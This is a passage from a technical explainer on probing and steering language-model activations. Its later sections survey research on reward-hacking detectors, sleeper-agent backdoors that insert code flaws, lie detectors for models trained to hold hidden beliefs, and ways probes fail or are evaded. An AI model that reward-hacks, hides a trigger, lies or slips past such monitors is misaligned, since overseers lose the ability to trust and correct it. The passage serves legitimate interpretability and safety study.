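Both moves change the answer to A, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes. In the last row, the network doesn't classify A's centroid as A, so an average of natural activations doesn't necessarily behave like any of them.

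The example shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that this is common. Grant and colleagues also measured difference-in-means moves in a real language model and found that the moved activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. They note that this doesn't make the method's conclusions wrong.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for moves that succeeded by the wrong route in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Most of their tests used two-way choices, such as "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They first planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the normal prompts, so they knew which moves succeeded by the wrong route. Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect these moves. On the pronoun task, they even tended to land closer to natural activations than the genuine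 successes did.

A better test was to confine the neurons in later layers to the ranges they have when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. When Liu and Chen applied this test to the original models, at most 0.2% of successful difference-in-means moves depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is reassuring for centroid moves, but the test has limits. It caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes for the more visible pathways, but only 0% to 2.6% when each planted neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. It also covered only neurons at the last position, not attention.

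### One direction with several effects

Even if a researcher has ruled out all of these problems, the vector from Chile to Argentina may not be the model's direction for that difference, and a longer vector may not mean more of it. John Hewitt, who introduced control tasks with Percy Liang, tested these two assumptions in November 2026.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find one vector v that steers language models towards four different tasks, depending on its length. One of these tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Adding α₁v steers towards only the first task, adding α₂v towards only the second, and so on. In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

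If v were a direction for one concept, a longer v should give a stronger version of the same behaviour. A nonlinear network doesn't have to work like that. Suppose one neuron starts firing when the vector's length passes 1, and another when it passes 2, and the second also cancels the first one's effect. A vector of length 1.5 then produces one behaviour and a vector of length 2.5 another. (This is only an illustration of how it could happen, not Hewitt's account of the models.)

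Hewitt searched for vectors with these strange properties, whereas a centroid difference is just a difference between averages. Hewitt doesn't accept that this makes averages more natural, and argues that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it formally. Grant and colleagues' centroid, which the network assigns to the wrong class, gives Hewitt's view some support. But the search still affects what the results imply. Rana didn't tune the centroid differences to change the model's answers, so their success is less likely to be a product of optimisation. Hewitt's experiments show that vectors with several unrelated effects exist, but not that centroid differences are among them.

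*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also counts against identifying a concept from a vector that steers successfully. It argues that many different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. In the simplest case, later layers ignore a vector n, so v and v + n steer equally well and we can't tell from the behaviour which one is the model's own direction.

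In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The two methods therefore don't identify the same directions, but the steering vectors aren't necessarily wrong, because the autoencoder may have failed to find the right features.

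Hewitt's results mean that a centroid move that works at one length is evidence only about that change to the activation, so a claim about the whole direction needs tests at other lengths. If the vector from Chile to Argentina codes the difference between the two answers, a half-length move should give them similar probabilities, and a move somewhat longer than the full vector should still produce "Argentina". If the model output "Brazil" at some intermediate length, the full-length move would still be a way to change the answer, but the researcher couldn't call the direction a scale from Chile to Argentina.

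## Removing a readable direction, and what monitors need

Moving an activation between centroids tests how a model responds to a signal the researcher adds. To find out whether the model relies on a signal that was already there, the researcher has to remove it and see what changes.

### The decoder's dictum

Before probes of language models became common, neuroscientists were already arguing about whether the brain uses the information that classifiers can decode from it. They train classifiers on brain scans to predict, for example, what a person is looking at, and often take a good score as a sign that the scanned region represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, use the term "decoder's dictum" for the assumption behind this, which is that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents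 the information.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject the dictum because a pattern represents something only if the rest of the brain can use it, whereas a classifier shows only that an outside observer can. Restricting the classifier to linear rules doesn't solve this problem. A neuron also computes something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so some neuron could in principle read what a linear classifier reads, but that doesn't mean any neuron does. They therefore want evidence that links the decoded pattern to the person's behaviour.

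Williams, Dang and Kanwisher reported a suggestive case in 2007. They could decode an object's category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognising objects. The pattern in the lateral occipital complex was stronger when people categorised the object correctly, but the researchers found no such link in early visual cortex.

Researchers can also control which properties are useful for a language model's task. Ravichander and colleagues did this in the study mentioned earlier, where models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also encoded properties that didn't help, such as a verb's tense. Much of this unneeded information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. In artificial tasks, the models encoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise in the training data.

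Such results don't tell us whether a particular model uses a particular piece of information, and for that researchers turn to removal.

### Projecting out a direction

Let v be the direction to remove, scaled to length one. The product h · v measures how far the activation extends along v, and subtracting that much of v leaves an activation with no component in that direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

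In the earlier two-coordinate example, the centroids of Argentina and Japan were (4, 2) and (1, 5), so v points along (1, −1). Removing that direction moves both centroids to (3, 3). An Argentine activation at (5, 3) moves to (4, 4), which keeps its component perpendicular to v.

The researcher applies this formula at one layer while the model processes a question, lets the remaining layers run and records the answer. She repeats this for many questions and compares the accuracy with that of the intact model. *Refit the Probe* expresses the result as a share of what the model had to lose:

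relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

If accuracy on a two-way task falls from 100% to 75%, the relative drop is 0.5.

She also needs to remove random directions, since any change to an activation might do some harm. On its own this is a weak control, as random moves were, because a random direction barely overlaps with any given signal. *Refit the Probe* adds a stricter control that removes random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. Removing these lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004 across 32 tests, so the larger drops from removing the probe's directions were not just due to the amount of variation removed.

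### What a small drop leaves open

Suppose a model writes a yes/no concept y into an activation twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the changed activations reads y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model also reads the second coordinate, its answers don't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model never used the concept.

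This example comes from *Refit the Probe*, which reports similar behavior in trained networks. The tests used small models for tasks such as parity, where the model reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd. After one direction was removed, a refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 trained models. Refitting probes of this kind takes a few minutes at most, and without it a small drop is hard to interpret.

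The paper also argues that a large drop is equally uninformative if a refitted probe still works, which seems too strong. On the task of counting open brackets, removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, while a refitted probe did as well as before. If removing random directions doesn't cause a similar drop, the later layers were using something along the removed direction. The surviving copy of the information shows only that the model could have worked without that direction.

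A small drop can also mean that the researcher removed almost nothing. Many programs rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting a probe, then divide the weights by the original standard deviations to get a direction in the model's own space. This division inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer), activations varied no more along the resulting parity direction than along a random one, and removing the parity direction caused a 0.02% drop.

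Choosing the layer where the probe is most accurate can also hide an effect. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the bracket probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%. Removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, causing a drop of 30 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction.

Finally, the model can restore the removed information in a later layer. In the Ponce question, the researcher might remove all trace of Argentina at the last position after layer 20, but attention in layer 21 could then copy the information back from the position of Ponce's name. She can repeat the removal at later layers and other positions, although each one increases the risk of breaking something else.

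### Removing the difference between centroids

In the two-copy example, removing the direction between the two centroids works better than removing an arbitrary probe direction. The centroids differ equally in both coordinates, so the direction between them is proportional to (1, 1), and removing it deletes both copies. In general, removing the difference between two centroids makes them identical, as it did for Argentina and Japan, so a refitted centroid probe can't distinguish the two classes. For 24 countries, the researcher has to remove all the directions that separate the centroids, and there are at most 23.

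Equal centroids still don't guarantee that the concept is gone. Let y be 1 for Argentines and −1 for Japanese people, let n be 1 for Spanish names and −1 for Japanese ones, and let the activation be (y, n). If names match citizenship for 80% of people, the centroids are (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6). Removing the direction between them leaves each activation with only its position at right angles to it, which is proportional to n − 0.6y:

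| Citizenship | Name | Share of people | n − 0.6y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine | Spanish | 40% | 0.4 |
| Argentine | Japanese | 10% | −1.6 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 40% | −0.4 |
| Japanese | Spanish | 10% | 1.6 |

Both countries now average zero, so a refitted centroid probe performs at chance, and the best weight for logistic regression is zero. But a rule that answers "Argentine" for every positive value is still right for 80% of people, because the sign indicates the language of the name. A nonlinear probe could identify citizenship exactly, since each of the four groups has its own value. A refitted probe at chance shows that one kind of probe has failed, and the researcher should try others before she calls the concept removed.

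### Amnesic probing

To remove surviving copies, researchers usually fit a probe, remove its direction, fit another probe to what remains, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used it to test whether a model uses a property. They removed a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could still fill in missing words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

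Removing part-of-speech information badly hurt BERT's word predictions, but removing information about where phrases begin and end hardly affected them, even though probes could decode both. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy didn't predict how much harm removal would do, so it was a poor guide to which properties BERT relied on to predict words.

*Refit the Probe* applied the same procedure to its small models, whose activations have 128 coordinates, and stopped after 100 directions if probes were still succeeding. The permutation task in the table requires the model to keep track of how three objects have been rearranged. LSTMs are an older kind of recurrent network. The figures are averages over four trained models:

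| Task and model | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe (chance) | Relative drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 19% (17%) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% (50%) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% (50%) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

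On parity and permutations, removing a single direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9%, so the longer procedure reversed the conclusion. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba model, removing the low-variance direction caused a loss of 0.02%, while removing 256 directions eliminated 89% of the model's accuracy above chance.

The LSTM row shows a weakness in this test too. A new probe still read parity with 86% accuracy, so the model can't have lost almost all its performance because parity had disappeared. The model's output weights relied on directions that had been removed, and unlike the probe, they weren't refitted to use the remaining ones. The paper identifies the same problem with removing a single direction, whereas this test removes 100.

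In one of the four Mamba models, a new probe scored 51.4% after 23 removals, but the model still solved the task as well as before. The removal took place after the last layer, so the model's answer at each position depended only on the changed activation there. That activation must still have contained parity in some form that the probes missed.

The random control also becomes harder to interpret as more directions are removed. Removing 100 random directions out of 128 leaves on average 22% of the squared length of any signal. That can be enough for a task with two answers, which may be why removing random directions did not lower performance on parity. Counting brackets needs finer distinctions, and the same control lowered performance on that task by 0.59. The comparison for brackets is much clearer with only 32 directions removed, where removing the probes' directions lowered performance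 by 0.83 and removing random ones lowered it by 0.04.

### What a large drop leaves open

A large drop can be collateral damage. The removal formula sets the activation's position along v to zero, but zero may be an unusual value. If ordinary activations range from 8 to 12 along v, the removal pushes every one of them far outside that range, and later layers may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Moving each activation to the average instead avoids this. If μ is the overall average activation, the formula becomes

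h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v)v

and the position along v becomes 10 for every activation.

The direction may also carry other information the model needs. If the direction for Argentina partly encodes Spanish names, removing it could make the model worse at recognising Ponce, and a wrong answer about citizenship would then be weak evidence of how the model represents citizenship. Iterative removal makes this more likely, because each new probe is fitted to any remaining correlate of the label.

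Subtracting a direction can cause similar damage. *Persona vectors monitoring and controlling character traits* describes models that had picked up traits such as sycophancy from flawed training data. Steering them against the trait's direction reversed the personality change but also made the models less intelligent. In an experiment that measured exam scores, the drop would have looked like evidence that the model used its sycophancy direction to solve exam questions.

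Removing random directions doesn't rule this out, because they rarely carry anything important. A better check is to test the model on tasks that shouldn't need the concept. If removing citizenship also makes the model worse at naming who wrote a novel or completing an ordinary sentence, the researcher has removed more than citizenship. She can also remove a different readable concept of similar strength, such as the person's profession, and see whether the model's answers to the citizenship questions get just as much worse.

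### Truth probes and a scholar from 1500

The direction a truth probe finds would be more useful if the model's answers depended on it. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (November 2026) tested whether they do by asking models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true".

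The probe and the answers moved together, so Ghosh tested whether the persona changes the model's answers by changing what it represents as true. Removing the truth directions shrank the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of accepted falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%.

A truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer tracked the behaviour more closely. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh concludes that the persona acts mainly through some other feature at that position. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when the persona came from fine-tuning.

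This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on these particular directions, and therefore that a lie detector built on them would be reading something other than what mainly produces the answer. It is weaker evidence that the models' answers don't depend on any representation of truth, because the probes were linear and the activations could contain further copies of the same information. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism.

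It also matters what the probe tracks when the model adopts a persona. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compares statements the persona would believe with statements on the same topics that it would reject. Both kinds are false today. If the probe rates only the first kind as more true under the persona, it follows what the persona would endorse. If it rates both kinds as more true, the persona may just have disturbed the probe.

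### Steering without a readable answer

The opposite mismatch occurs with function vectors, which Nadaf built from worked examples of a task. They sometimes steered a model successfully even though the model's own output vectors couldn't decode the answer at any layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a function vector at layer 4 made the model name a country's capital correctly in 88% of cases, but the right word was among the readout's ten highest-scoring words in at most 5.6% of cases.

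These two figures come from different runs. Nadaf applied the readout to prompts without the added vector, and in those runs the model may never have retrieved the capital. When Nadaf repeated the readout with the vector added, the results varied by model. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the readout for an object's colour rose from 1.2% to 91.8%, so the vector led the model to compute an answer that the readout could detect. In Llama, the readout for capitals rose only to 7.8%.

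Nadaf suggests that in Llama the vector changes how later layers process the text without writing a readable answer. But at the last layer this readout is the model's prediction of the next token, so if the model is about to name the right capital, that capital should rank near the top. The scoring probably explains part of the discrepancy. Steering counted as a success if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the readout was scored only on the capital's first token directly after the prompt. An output of "the city of Paris" would therefore count as a steering success but could fail the readout test.

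Nadaf trained a small neural network as a stronger probe. It put the right capital among its top ten in 39.6% of held-out cases, 27 percentage points above its control task, so the unsteered activations contain some information about capitals that the output vectors miss. For the colours of objects, the same kind of probe reached 82% to 88%, but the control probes reached 88% to 99%, because there are so few common colours that a list of ten covers most of them, whatever the activation contains.

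Finding no sign of a particular answer in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model won't give that answer. An intervention or an earlier part of the prompt may already have made the answer likely, even though the readout can't yet detect it.

### Information that serves one task and not another

A model can use the same readable information for one task but not for another. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's work on a "global workspace" in its Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues assigned every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. They found each direction by measuring how small changes in an activation affect the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later, and averaging over a thousand prompts. The direction for "Spanish" thus represents a tendency to produce "Spanish" when the context calls for it.

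They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language, and gave it four kinds of task. In all four, the language's name was about equally readable from the activations. They then swapped the activation's components along "Spanish" and "French". The model now said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The results were much the same across eight passages.

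A researcher who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the model doesn't use this direction, and testing only the questions would have led to the opposite conclusion. The model needs information about which language to use in order to write Spanish, so it must get that information from other parts of the activation or from other positions.

The second experiment used the width of a text's lines. When the model continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its own lines at roughly the right place, but no number was readable from the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the width, numbers became readable, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines. So whether a concept is readable in this form also depends on the task, and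 a probe's score on one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

They also examined the kind of average that a centroid probe uses. Some questions have an unstated intermediate step, such as a country the model has to work out before it can name the capital. For these questions, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied the same country and subtracted the average over all countries. They split this centred centroid into a part made up of token directions, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder.

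When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged only the token part, the answer changed to match the new country in 61% of cases across 90 questions. Exchanging the much larger remainder did so in 28%. That effect also depended mostly on the token part, which later layers apparently rebuilt from the remainder. When they exchanged the remainder but held the token part fixed, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of what distinguishes a centroid can therefore be of little use to the model in answering a given type of question, although it may help a probe recognise the class.

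Their removal experiment also partly answers the objection about collateral damage. At each position across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active token directions, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed, whereas a general breakdown would have lowered them too.

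### Prediction without a cause

People who build monitors can reply that a detector for dangerous behaviour is useful if its alarms are reliable, just as a barometer helps to predict storms it doesn't cause. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model would behave differently without the direction that the detector reads.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes detectors of this kind. Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task without doing what the developers wanted, for example by copying a solution from memory when the instructions forbid it. Goodfire tested three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. To find a signal, it took the difference between the mean activations on two classes of simple, artificial code examples, which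 is the direction of a two-class centroid probe.

Goodfire then searched internet text for the passages that produced the highest readings along this direction. One was about manufacturers who design computer chips to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. Neither resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction responds to a general idea of gaming a measure. The passages don't show that the model uses the direction when it cheats. According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that a second language model misses when reading the first one's written reasoning, and they work well beyond their training data. Developers could use a probe's alarm to pause a run or to find tasks that can't be solved honestly, and neither use requires the direction to cause the cheating.

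Reliable prediction is hard to achieve, though, and it depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If half of all runs involve hacking, 95% of its alarms are correct. If 1% of runs do, only 15% of its alarms are correct, and at 0.1% the figure is below 2%. The AUC is the same in all three cases. A detector tested on models that reward-hack in most runs therefore needs a separate test on a large number of honest runs, with the alarm threshold fixed in advance.

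The honest runs should include difficult ones, such as an agent writing software to catch cheating or reading a report about a cheating scandal. The agent's activations will strongly represent cheating even though it is doing exactly what it was asked to do, so a detector that responds to the topic will flag these runs. Developers should also compare the detector with a text classifier, although a probe that does no better than the classifier may still be worth using if it takes less compute to run.

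### Monitors on new data

Anthropic's earlier work on "sleeper agents" shows how well a simple detector can appear to work. These models behave normally until the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024, and then insert security flaws into code. Anthropic built a detector from only two texts, one in which the model answered "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI and one in which it answered "yes". The difference between the model's activations on the two texts distinguished prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text contained the trigger or any code.

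Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953, a sign that the two groups of prompts were unusually far apart. Anthropic suspected that inserting the trigger had created this gap, and left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

More recently, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a language model that judged the written reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. The probes and the classifier did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The judge of written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, partly because the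 researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by finding them in the written reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Their result also shows that good performance on one source of lies, even across dozens of models, doesn't guarantee good performance on another.

Probes can also fail when the form of the input changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set out to detect attempts to misuse Google's Gemini for cyberattacks, and found that existing kinds of probe failed when moved from short texts to long ones. New probe designs fixed the problem with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle multi-turn conversations and deliberate attempts to evade them. The findings informed probes that now run on public versions of Gemini. Kramár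 and colleagues recommend pairing the probes, which need little compute, with a language model prompted to check for misuse. The combination gave the best accuracy and still needed little compute.

Personas can also weaken a detector. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that directions for traits such as assertiveness change with the character a model is playing, and that probes built on the standard assistant may work less well as the model moves away from it. A monitor for bad behaviour is most likely to be needed when the model has moved away from the standard assistant, so its test data should include such cases.

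Even a detector that passes all these tests may be useless for changing the model. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden triggers in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used for its sleeper-agent detectors, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who suspects a hidden trigger usually doesn't know what it is. These were different models from Anthropic's, so the result doesn't show that the original detectors read a direction with no effect.

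When developers train a model to lower a detector's readings, it matters whether the model's cheating depends on the direction that the detector reads. If it doesn't, training can remove the signal and leave the cheating in place. The detector would then raise fewer alarms, and the developers would need independently labelled runs to notice that the model was cheating as much as before.
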